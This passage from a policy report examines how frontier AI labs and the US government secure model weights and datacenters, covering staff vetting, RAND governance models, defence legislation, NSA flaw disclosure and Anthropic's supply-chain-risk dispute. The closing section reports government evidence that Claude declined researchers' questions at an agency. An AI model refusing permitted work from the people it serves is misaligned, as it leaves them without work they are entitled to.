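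Some campaigners want much closer scrutiny. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group that calls for democratic oversight of AI, argues that weak federal oversight and the presence of foreign nationals in AI companies could expose sensitive information. In her view, knowing what a lab is working on and who its partners are is useful to a spy even without a whole model. The best argument for her position is that an authoritarian government can pressure an engineer by threatening parents who live within its reach, which is harder to do if they live in the United States.

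One objection is that nationality is a poor guide to loyalty. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI were American citizens with clearances who spied for Moscow for years. Judging people by nationality also puts many innocent people under suspicion. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022, after critics complained that it cast suspicion on scientists with Chinese ties. The department's head of national security accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

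The other objection is that the labs would lose people they can't replace, some of whom might go to work for a rival country. Anthropic offers to sponsor visas even in its advertisement for someone to run physical security at its North American datacenters. It evidently doesn't think it can easily fill such posts with citizens alone.

Defenders of strict vetting can reply that if only a few dozen people can reach the weights, the lab need only vet those few closely. This answer works well for most engineers but less well for researchers who study the inside of a model, because they need access to the weights. A lab that quietly kept foreign nationals out of those research jobs would still be discriminating, though on a smaller scale.

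It would be fairer to ask everyone in a sensitive post the same questions about money, relatives under a hostile government's control and unexplained foreign contacts, and to judge the answers case by case. But people could still be judged on evidence they can't see. A federal employee who loses a clearance can normally see at least some of the reasons and appeal, while an engineer whose lab moves them to another team after an unexplained tip from an agency has no comparable procedure and may never learn why.

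All of this concerns the lab's own staff. The cooling contractor's workers change from month to month, and the lab may never learn their names, so escorting them is usually more realistic than investigating their backgrounds.

### Walls, cables and cooling

A lab can change its rules about repair orders within weeks, but changing the building may mean shutting it down. Radio shielding, for instance, only works if it has no gaps, so every pipe and cable passing through it needs a specially treated opening. A builder can add these openings cheaply before the equipment arrives. Adding them later means moving the racks out, and the accelerators earn nothing in the meantime. If the lab's cables share a duct with another tenant's, separating them may also mean opening floors and walls.

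Cooling systems are easy to overlook because they contain no secret data. Small computers control the pumps and chillers, and manufacturers may service these controllers over the internet. In October 2026, attackers compromised refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until the shops had to throw food away, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). The same kind of attack on a datacenter could halt a training run. A fully isolated site therefore needs cooling controls that work without a connection to the manufacturer, and on-site staff who can repair them.

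WilmerHale advises developers to find out where the power, cooling and security equipment comes from, who updates its software and which systems can communicate with the outside before they buy anything. It also advises them to write each party's security duties into the contracts then, while they can still choose another supplier.

A lab that gets involved after construction can only choose among existing buildings, so Anthropic wants its regional security lead to take part "from the earliest design conversations" until the builders hand over the site.

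Anthropic's preparations show that work on network isolation can advance faster than work on physical security. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, run real workloads in them to see how much they would reduce productivity, and looked into which systems would take longest to change. It now plans to run finished models in isolated environments in the near future. It gives no figure for the lost productivity, and it acknowledges that it had not focused on physical security to the same extent.

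That month it added datacenter physical security and platform security to a list of improvements, a strong majority of which it aims to complete by July 2027. It also thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the model that most needs a secure datacenter could exist months before the datacenter is ready.

### Datacenters abroad

In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, WilmerHale reports. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that datacenters may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. These attackers don't need to steal anything, but most of the text in the documents on model security covers encryption, vetting and speed limits on outgoing data,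 which don't keep a datacenter running after it is bombed.

A strike could also make theft easier. Firefighters, soldiers and emergency repair crews would enter without repair orders, badge readers might have no power, and damaged machines might be left in a car park with their disks still inside. A lab with model weights at the site would need to be able to withdraw the decryption keys remotely and account for every disk afterwards.

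In peacetime the host country's laws matter more than its air defences, because they determine whether the police can seize a server and what a contractor may ask its workers. An American lab can't get US clearances for local technicians, and the US government may have no records on them. WilmerHale suggests developers assess a country's legal environment and the region's stability before building there. A lab can also keep its strongest models at home and serve weaker ones abroad, but some foreign customers would then get a worse product, and others may insist that their data stay in their country.

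In November 2026 the United States and partner countries signed a declaration under Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. Business Today reports that the signatories committed to stronger safeguards against the theft or illicit transfer of sensitive AI technologies where this could give someone a military or intelligence advantage. They will set up working groups on supply chain weaknesses. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the partners had agreed to treat the security of these technologies and the infrastructure behind them as a shared responsibility.

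These are commitments between governments, and datacenter operators can't apply them directly because they contain no reported rules about who may enter a data hall or repair a server. The working groups could still take up a problem that companies can't solve alone. A lab with machines in a partner country may want to know whether a technician has ties to a hostile intelligence service, and the host government is much more likely than the lab to have records on that person.

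## How a voluntary requirement becomes binding

Most of the requirements described so far bind a company only if it agrees to them. A lab can rewrite its safety policy, ignore the SL5 draft or turn down a partnership with the NSA, and usually face nothing worse than criticism. Other industries also began with largely voluntary requirements, until the government or an industry body made them follow common security rules. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines how this happened and what it suggests for AI.

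The paper compares seven sets of rules by its own count, although its table lists eight. The rules cover chemical plants, nuclear plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, classified work, defence contractors' networks and the government's cloud services. The paper also draws on interviews held in early 2025 with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

Few of the interviewees worked at AI labs at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. There was also too little public data on how secure the regulated companies were to establish which rules worked best. The study is therefore a good guide to how enforcement works and goes wrong, but its ratings of four possible models for AI are a matter of judgement.

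| Model | Who writes the rules | Who inspects | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government enforcement | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The regulator's staff, with hackers from the NSA or CISA | Fines, a halt to training or deployment, public exposure |
| Authorisation for federal use | The office that approves cloud services for agencies | An accredited firm that the lab chooses | Loss of government business |
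| Industry certification | A consortium of labs and security experts | An accredited outside auditor | Loss of the certificate, bad publicity |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each lab, perhaps using NIST's voluntary standards | Nobody, unless the lab invites them | No official penalty |

Mitch and colleagues designed all four for AI developers. A company that only runs datacenters or makes chips would be affected by the rules mostly through its contracts with a lab.

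### A law with inspectors

The strictest approach needs a new act of Congress, which would turn CAISI into a regulator under a five-member board appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The regulator would sort developers by how much computing they use to train a model. Above 10^26 operations, a developer would have to plan its defences against foreign states and submit to regular audits and government attempts to break into its systems. Between 10^23 and 10^26, it would have to meet a fixed baseline and pass a yearly audit. Below 10^23, it would register its models and certify its own compliance with the baseline.

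The baseline could be roughly SL3. Read literally, this would require a start-up with a small model to reach a level that Thiergart guessed in 2025 most frontier labs were only beginning to work on. A real law would probably need a much lighter bottom tier or none.

For the largest models, the regulator would set goals, such as preventing sophisticated state hackers from stealing or altering the weights, as well as detailed rules. The lab would choose how to meet each goal, and the regulator would review its plan. People who work under existing rules disagree about which approach is better. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for classified work were easier to follow because they left little room for doubt. Others found detailed rules too rigid. A rule requiring a fence, for example, makes little sense for a university laboratory on an open campus. But compliance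 with a goal is harder to check, and few people outside the intelligence agencies can judge whether a lab's plan would stop a foreign state.

A lab that failed an inspection would first get a deadline, such as 30 days for a critical flaw. If it missed the deadline, it could face fines ranging from $100,000 for gaps in its paperwork to $10 million for the worst failures, which might also bring perhaps $5 million a day. A cap might limit the total to 2 percent of annual revenue, or $1 billion for a lab with revenue of $50 billion. The largest fines would take 198 days to reach that cap. A lab in a close race might decide to pay the fines. It would probably worry more about an order to stop training, but a government that wants American labs to stay ahead would be slow to give one.

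The programme for chemical plants is the closest precedent. It applied only to plants with certain quantities of dangerous chemicals, much as the AI law would apply its strictest rules only above a certain amount of computing. Plants had to meet 18 security goals, and federal officials reviewed their plans. But the Department of Homeland Security did not revise its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. AI guidance that old would predate the models it was supposed to protect. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce the rules.

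Computing is also a cruder measure of risk than a quantity of chemicals. The size of a chlorine tank roughly indicates how much harm it can do, but a lab can reproduce much of a large model's ability in a smaller one that might fall into a lower tier.

In other respects AI should be easier to regulate. More than a million organisations must follow the federal rules on health records, and the office that enforces them was once down to 60 investigators. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards. Only about a dozen companies develop frontier models, so a fairly small team of inspectors could get to know each one well.

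### A condition of selling to the government

The government can also set security conditions on what it buys, which requires no new law. Under this approach, the White House budget office would order agencies to buy AI only from authorised developers. The office that runs FedRAMP, the approval scheme for cloud services, would write the requirements. These would depend on the data a model handles, ranging from SL1–SL3 for personnel files to SL5 for secret and top-secret intelligence.

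At its highest level, this requirement is stricter than the proposed law, which aims for SL3 and SL4 even for the largest models. But nobody has shown that a lab can reach SL5 and keep working normally. If no lab could, the government would have to waive the rule or do without the best models in its most sensitive work. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that demanding conditions could deter developers from taking government contracts at all.

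Federal agencies can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services, so the labs can sell to the government without applying all of its security controls to the systems where they develop the models. A thief could still try to steal a model from those systems, even if the agency's copy is well protected.

FedRAMP also had too few people to approve services, and companies waited so long for authorisation that some agencies used unapproved ones. For years, the Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found that some didn't require multifactor authentication, which is part of SL1 on RAND's scale. Many contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

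### A certificate from the industry

Labs could instead set up their own consortium to write standards, approve auditors and publish a list of certified models. Government officials would attend without a vote. Joining would be voluntary, but the consortium could revoke the certificate of a member that broke the rules and publish its failures.

The electricity industry also began with voluntary standards, which it adopted after a power failure in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in the United States and Canada. Some companies never fully followed them. The industry's own standards body eventually asked Congress for the power to punish offenders and got it in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. The industry still drafts the rules, and a federal regulator approves and enforces them. Even so, government auditors found in 2019 that the cybersecurity standards fell short of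 recognised best practice.

It took forty years and two huge blackouts to get this far. A blackout is impossible to hide, but a state could steal a model's weights without anyone outside the lab finding out, so AI might never have the kind of public failure that moved Congress to act.

The payment card industry has no law of its own, but it has detailed security rules for shops, banks and payment companies, and shops that want to take cards have a strong reason to comply. Inspection has been the weak point. When researchers tested the scanning tools that check compliance, some of the tools missed known flaws, and some businesses received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

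No organisation has as much power over AI labs as card companies have over shops, but a leading chip supplier may come closest, because most labs and operators need its accelerators. Nvidia already says it will make foreign cloud companies install its tracking software, and it could in principle demand an industry security certificate too. But it would then have to refuse sales to some of its largest customers whenever they failed an audit.

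### Help without obligation

The United States relies mostly on self-regulation with some government help. NIST's draft SP 800-239 and the partnerships under section 4(c) of NSPM-11 fit this model. Mitch and colleagues rate this approach lowest for security but best for avoiding burdens on industry. They think it can still help where labs need something only the government has, such as intelligence about attackers.

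The government has previously set up several platforms for sharing threat information that companies hardly used or that didn't improve the quality of the information. People interviewed for the study complained about having to deal with too many agencies and said that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on. Mitch and colleagues recommend a single agency as the main contact for labs.

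Voluntary work on standards may be more useful, because officials can't put a requirement into a law or contract until somebody has worded it precisely. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from SL2 to SL4 with five existing standards and guides, including SP 800-53. They found no detailed standard anywhere for several measures, including monitoring how people and programs use the weights, setting decoys for thieves, and vetting investors who could influence the lab. Existing standards don't cover limits on outgoing data either, although the SL5 design depends on those limits.

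Mitch and colleagues argue that the choice of model depends mainly on how dangerous policymakers think frontier AI will become, and they don't recommend one over the others. Inspectors and fines are a small burden if a stolen model could help kill thousands of people. But a lab already has a strong reason to protect its model if theft would mostly mean losing its lead.

### What Congress has put into defence contracts

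Washington has gone furthest with procurement. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the Pentagon must then add the framework to its contract rules and to its certification programme for contractors. Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon will have to comply.

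The word "host" in section 1513 brings in datacenter operators directly, instead of leaving each lab to negotiate with them. The framework could cover locks and guards as well as software. This makes the section the most promising existing route to binding rules for AI datacenters.

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, notes, though, that Congress also wants the requirements tailored to balance costs against benefits. The requirements will cover AI that companies supply to the Pentagon, so a lab might secure one datacenter for its military customers and leave the rest as they are. The act became law on 18 December 2025, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published the framework yet. Contractors don't have to follow it until it is in their contracts.

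In section 1512, Congress also gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a security policy for its own AI. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* describes the policy as covering security throughout a system's life, staff training and threats specific to AI. The requirement applies to the department, and will affect companies only if it changes what the department asks of them.

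The fiscal 2027 act was still a bill in early December 2026. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, a week after the Senate failed to start debate on its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House bill would set up a programme to collect and fix AI incidents and security flaws across the Pentagon. It also contains a framework for approving and deploying AI models faster, including their security authorisation, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Faster approval may be sensible where the old process wasted time, but it also gives officials less time to ask where a lab keeps its model weights.

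These provisions cover the Pentagon's own use of AI. The chip-security bills that may become part of the final act would apply more broadly to the private sector, but they address where chips go.

### Systems that belong to the government

The president can order federal agencies to act without waiting for Congress. Section 4(b) of NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), requires his science adviser and budget director to produce a roadmap by 3 September 2026 for the computing that national security agencies need. The roadmap should include new AI computing facilities with "the appropriate high security requirements", if Congress provides the money. The order does not define those requirements. If the agencies choose something close to SL5, they could become the first customers for hardware that no commercial lab will yet pay for.

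Sections 5(e) and 5(f) of NSPM-11 required officials to write baseline security practices and verification methods. These could supply a rule and a way to test compliance with it. Both documents were due on 3 October, and neither seems to be public. Officials may keep the verification methods classified.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, which include rigorous security measures for the AI that agencies use. This applies to subcontractors too, so a datacenter operator that works for a lab could lose government business. But the clause seems aimed mainly at companies that might withdraw or restrict a model the military depends on, and agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

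The rules for classified and military computers are stronger. Under NSPM-12, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), a committee of senior officials issues directives that every agency with such a system must follow. The Pentagon, the intelligence community, the White House budget office and the NSA each have a member on the committee. In an emergency, the NSA director can also order an agency to protect a system, even one that a company runs for the agency. A commercial datacenter that hosts classified work for the military could therefore receive such an order through its customer.

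No lab, operator or chip supplier has a seat on the committee. Cloud companies that already host national security systems can advise it, but only on secure settings. The committee had until 10 October 2026 to ask them for recommendations, and it decides independently whether to pass these on to the NSA.

NSPM-12 may also extend NIST's work to these systems, because it makes NIST's relevant standards the minimum for them unless the committee decides otherwise. If NIST turns SP 800-239 into a set of controls, military datacenters might have to meet them, while a commercial datacenter with a more capable model could ignore them. It is uncertain whether the memorandum would cover those controls, because it refers to standards and NIST calls documents in that series guidelines.

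### Federal land

For six months, the federal government could also set security conditions for companies that leased its land. In Executive Order 14141 of 14 January 2025, President Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to find sites they could lease to companies for large AI datacenters. Leaseholders would have had to follow cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards meant to protect both the equipment and the model weights on the site.

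President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14318. He kept the idea of opening federal land to datacenters but focused on faster permits and dropped the condition about weights. Agencies can still write security terms into individual leases, but no general order now requires them to.

Offering federal land is an attractive way to impose security requirements because the government can set its terms before construction, when security is cheapest to add. This works only if federal sites offer something private land doesn't, such as quick access to power. Otherwise a company that dislikes the conditions will build elsewhere.

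### Foreign investors, data and equipment

Several older national security laws already apply to private datacenters. WilmerHale advises developers to check whether a foreign investor, even one with a minority stake, could trigger a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The committee also reviews some property deals near military bases and ports. It can make approval conditional on security measures as specific as limits on who may enter a server room. But it may never review a datacenter with only American owners.

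The Justice Department's Data Security Program restricts deals that would give China and other countries of concern access to large collections of personal data or some government-related data. These deals can include contracts with suppliers or employees, so the program could affect who services a datacenter's machines, but it wasn't written for model weights.

The Commerce Department can block purchases of communications technology from companies that a foreign adversary controls. It also enforces the export controls, including the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips abroad. All these laws are binding now, and violations can be very expensive. The laws keep certain investors, customers and suppliers away from a datacenter, but they don't set a general standard for protecting what is inside.

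### Calling AI critical infrastructure

In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the government to declare AI a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the 16 it already recognises. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the new sector would include model weights, datacenters and chips, as well as the companies that develop models. CISA would lead the sector's cybersecurity work.

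A designation would give companies access to government services, many of them free, including help after a break-in, security software and live threat intelligence tailored to the sector. The designation would also raise AI's priority when agencies decide how to use their limited staff. Labs that now deal with several agencies might get one main contact, though a former Homeland Security official told Johnson that he expected agencies to fight over the role.

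The designation would not by itself require companies to follow security rules. The chemical industry is still one of the 16 sectors, but CISA lost the power to enforce security rules at chemical plants when the rules' separate legal basis expired. Electricity companies and nuclear plants have to follow security rules because Congress passed specific laws. A designation might make similar laws for AI easier to pass, since it would settle which companies belong to the sector and which agency deals with them.

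### The White House Accord

The most prominent promise of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has almost nothing to do with datacenters. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

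The controls are meant to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. None of the four layers covers who may enter a datacenter, where a company stores its model weights or how it should prevent theft. The closest item is a promise that models won't hack into other systems, which a lab might keep partly by restricting its outgoing connections.

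Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it includes no penalties, no agency to supervise the companies and no official certificate. It also doesn't specify what the auditor has to test. This makes it weaker than the industry certification that Mitch and colleagues describe, in which every member follows the same standard and can lose its certificate.

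On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some dates, CNA (2026) reports. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls and aim to have held a first board committee meeting on the accord. None of these dates concerns datacenter security.

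The agreement could still come to cover datacenters. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices for the safety of their systems, and these could include protecting model weights. A lab could also ask its new auditor to look at the datacenters it rents. But Amazon and Microsoft, which host other labs' models, did not sign, so the auditor would need their permission to enter their buildings.

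### The levers compared

The table starts with the levers that have the most legal force and gives their status in early December 2026.

| Lever | Legal force | Who has to act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, including the remote-access rule | Binding | Sellers of chips and servers, foreign datacenter operators | In force |
| Foreign-investment review | Binding | Parties to certain deals with foreign investors | In force |
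| Data Security Program | Binding | Companies with large sets of personal data or with government-related data | In force |
| Directives under NSPM-12 | Binding on agencies | Agencies with national security systems, and companies through their contracts | In force |
| Pentagon AI security framework, section 1513 | Binding once it is in a contract | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon | Required by law, apparently unpublished |
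| Baseline practices under NSPM-11 | Binding on companies only through contracts | National security agencies and their suppliers | Due in October 2026, apparently unpublished |
| Fiscal 2027 defence act | None until it passes | Mainly the Pentagon, and chip suppliers if the chip bills stay in | Before Congress |
| Security conditions on federal land | None, unless a lease contains them | Companies that lease federal sites | General order revoked in July 2025 |
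| Critical infrastructure designation | No security duties by itself | Labs, operators and chip suppliers | Proposed |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six companies, mainly for their models' behaviour | First deadline on 31 December 2026 |

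## Who decides, who can see the rules, and who checks

On 4 August 2026, White House staff showed AI companies a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, which the government does not plan to publish. The executive order of 2 June had told officials to write it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) and other reports. The meeting was private, and government, labs and a chip supplier had rarely discussed AI security rules together before.

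### Whether the rules should be secret

The framework mainly covers how to test models, but it also covers how to store them. The government can review a model for up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that during that time the model stays in a high-security environment, detailed logs record who uses it, and employees get only limited access. Outsiders can't tell whether "high-security" means something like SL3 or something like SL5.

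Even the companies that attended the meeting may not be sure what the final text says. They had commented on a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so they are partly relying on memory (Axios, *Scoop*, 9 September 2026). An engineer who has to set up secure storage from a colleague's memory of the meeting will probably get some details wrong.

There are good reasons to keep some security rules secret. If a rule gives guards 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, a burglar who reads it knows how long he has. A list of what inspectors check helps a spy work out what they don't check. Some rules would reveal the intelligence behind them. For instance, if one make of network switch were suddenly banned, a foreign intelligence service that was exploiting it would know that somebody had found out.

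But experts can't find mistakes in a rule they can't read. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a good system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The US government partly follows this principle when protecting its own secrets. It publishes the construction rules for the rooms where agencies handle their most sensitive information, including alarm response times, but the NSA keeps its detailed limits on equipment emissions classified.

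Secrecy can also keep companies from following the rules. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry fears that companies that weren't briefed won't volunteer for a review they know little about. Despite the secrecy, officials told the companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

The White House seems to have chosen most of this secrecy itself. In the CNN report *White House to meet with top AI companies*, Gold (2026) writes that the June order keeps the details from the public and classifies many of the standards. Axios reports that the order classifies only the process for measuring a model's cyber abilities and neither requires nor forbids publication of the rest. The Axios account is more specific and probably right.

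On 9 September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asks it to disclose the standards, the requirements and how the process works. It also argues that Congress needs the full text to write a law on frontier AI. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

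The secrecy is hardest to defend for the definitions of which models are covered. The framework applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. One person familiar with it told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". Labs need clearer definitions to know whether the rules apply to them, and a foreign spy would gain little from those definitions.

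For datacenters, the government could publish each requirement and how to test it, but keep the details of each site secret. A public rule might require hardware to slow outgoing data enough that copying the weights would take at least 90 days. The lab could keep secret the actual speed limit and the locations of its sensors and decoy weights. Outsiders could then debate whether 90 days is enough without learning how to get into a particular building.

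### Who gets a seat

CNN reported that large AI companies worked closely with the White House on both the June order and the framework. There is a sensible case for this. These companies have the models that foreign states most want to steal, and they know which controls would stop their researchers from working. A small group can also agree quickly and discuss real break-ins privately. A start-up with an ordinary model has much less to contribute on keeping out a foreign intelligence service.

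Companies that help write the rules may favour themselves, even without meaning to, because a large lab may not notice that a requirement is expensive. If a security programme costs $50 million a year regardless of company size, a lab with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a lab with revenue of $100 million would spend half. A university would struggle with more than the cost, since it has foreign students, open buildings and a new group of researchers every year.

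In October, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has similarly warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes how this could help or hurt their developers. Avoiding a government review may help them catch up with the leaders, but customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some companies that publish weights don't know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models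 that worry Washington most.

Nvidia had an interest in the outcome because developers of open models buy its chips and its chief executive campaigns for open models. He met the president and the commerce secretary the week before the meeting. None of the reports shows that Nvidia obtained the exclusion, but outsiders can't compare the draft with the final text to check.

It makes sense for datacenter security rules to treat open models differently. Nobody needs to guard weights that anyone can download, and a strict rule on storing them would amount to a ban on publishing. The developer still has to protect the training run from sabotage and its unpublished methods from theft. After release, users need a way to check that their copy matches the developer's published version. All of this would cost far less than a sealed building.

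Small companies that are exempt from the rules still have a reason to want a say in them. A cloud provider that tightens security in its data halls for a frontier lab may pass some of the cost on to a university renting machines in the same building, and the university would have had no chance to suggest a cheaper control.

NIST's process is much fairer in this respect because anyone could read the draft SP 800-239 and send objections. But the public agenda of its July workshop listed no speaker from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, all of which attended the private White House meeting two weeks later. The labs may have cared more about a framework that could delay their products. They may also talk more freely in private, so a fully public process could lose input from some of the people who know most. Officials could hear confidential evidence from the labs and still publish the requirements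 for everyone to criticise before they take effect.

### The NSA's two missions

The NSA breaks into foreign computers and helps protect American ones. These missions conflict when it finds a flaw in equipment that both sides use. For example, if it discovered a way to read the memory of a common Nvidia accelerator, it might use the flaw to spy on a Chinese lab that owns the chip. Telling Nvidia would let the company fix the flaw for everybody, possibly including the Chinese lab, but keeping quiet would leave American labs exposed to any other spy who finds it.

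The government has a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its charter in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw not yet publicly known submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA runs the secretariat, which notifies the other agencies with an interest in the flaw. Those agencies have five working days to agree or object.

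If the agencies can't settle a disagreement, it goes to a board with members from about ten departments and agencies, including the military, the CIA, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The board considers how many people use the product, how easily somebody else could find the flaw, how much damage the flaw could do and whether the maker can fix it. It weighs these against the flaw's value for spying, military operations and police work. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to a higher level. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it has to review the decision every year.

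Under the charter, disclosure is normally in the national interest, but agencies may be unable to disclose a flaw if they got it from a foreign partner or a seller under a confidentiality agreement. An annex also exempts from review the discovery that a device has no security features by design. This could matter for accelerators whose makers deliberately leave the memory unencrypted, because the NSA might know a good way to exploit that choice and not have to submit it to the board.

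A company normally learns that the board has reviewed a flaw in its product only if the board decides to disclose it. An agency then tells the company, usually within seven working days. The company has no member on the board and can't appeal. The government may also tell some organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. A lab might therefore receive advice to switch off a feature on its servers and never find out whether the NSA knew of a real attack or was just being careful.

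The public gets a few numbers. According to a summary that became public in early 2025, agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten they had considered in earlier years. The summary did not give the number they kept secret, so readers cannot tell whether the agencies disclosed most of the flaws or only a small share.

The best-known failure is EternalBlue, an attack on Microsoft Windows that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft only after it learned that somebody had taken its tools. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the attack in April, and criminals and state hackers used it that spring and summer to damage computers around the world. The NSA did much better in January 2020, when it publicly reported a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates instead of keeping it for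 spying.

Defenders of the NSA's double role argue that an agency that attacks networks gives better advice on defending them. This argument is strong at SL5, where few other organisations know what the attackers can do. Critics want a separate defensive agency, which companies could trust with their network plans. President Obama's review group recommended one in 2013. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive directorates in 2016, then set up a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019. A separate agency would probably make it easier for companies to share information, but somebody in the government would still have to decide whether to disclose each flaw.

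AI makes the conflict larger. Under the June order, the NSA director decides which models the framework covers, according to Nolan. Some of these models are extremely good at finding software flaws, so officials reviewing a model might find many in a few weeks. The charter was written years before such models existed, and a board that reviews flaws one at a time could fall behind.

A lab could protect itself somewhat if the NSA promised, in their partnership agreement, to report every flaw it finds in the lab's own systems during a joint exercise and not to use the lab's network plans for any other purpose. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 doesn't require either promise, and the lab would have trouble checking whether the agency had kept them.

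### Whether a lab can refuse

A lab that receives threat warnings and vetting help from the government could lose them if it annoys the government. This concern is more concrete because Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

Agencies can grant temporary waivers, and the White House gives "threat intelligence sharing" as one possible reason. An agency that ended its contracts with a lab might therefore need a waiver to keep sharing warnings under one of those contracts. The agency's head must report each waiver to two of the president's advisers, but section 3(b) does not require a report to Congress. The section 4(c) partnerships do not have to be contracts, so it is unclear how many of them a termination would affect.

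Government officials had already used stronger powers against Anthropic. The company's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon insisted on using the models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which no administration had done to an American company before. The government could then tell contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their military work.

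Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz connect section 3(b) to this dispute in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, describes the memorandum as a way for the government to manage its dependence on technology it doesn't own. The memorandum offers companies contracts and help with security, and threatens to end the contracts if they keep control over a deployed system. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading lab.

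In August a federal court in California threw out one of the two designations, finding that the law behind it was about adversaries and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers interference by "any person", and the majority decided that the government didn't have to show hostile intent (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026).

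The government argues that an army can't rely on a model that may refuse an instruction during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence: at one agency, Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court's majority found the Pentagon's fear of losing lives reasonable. It also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements, prompted the designation.

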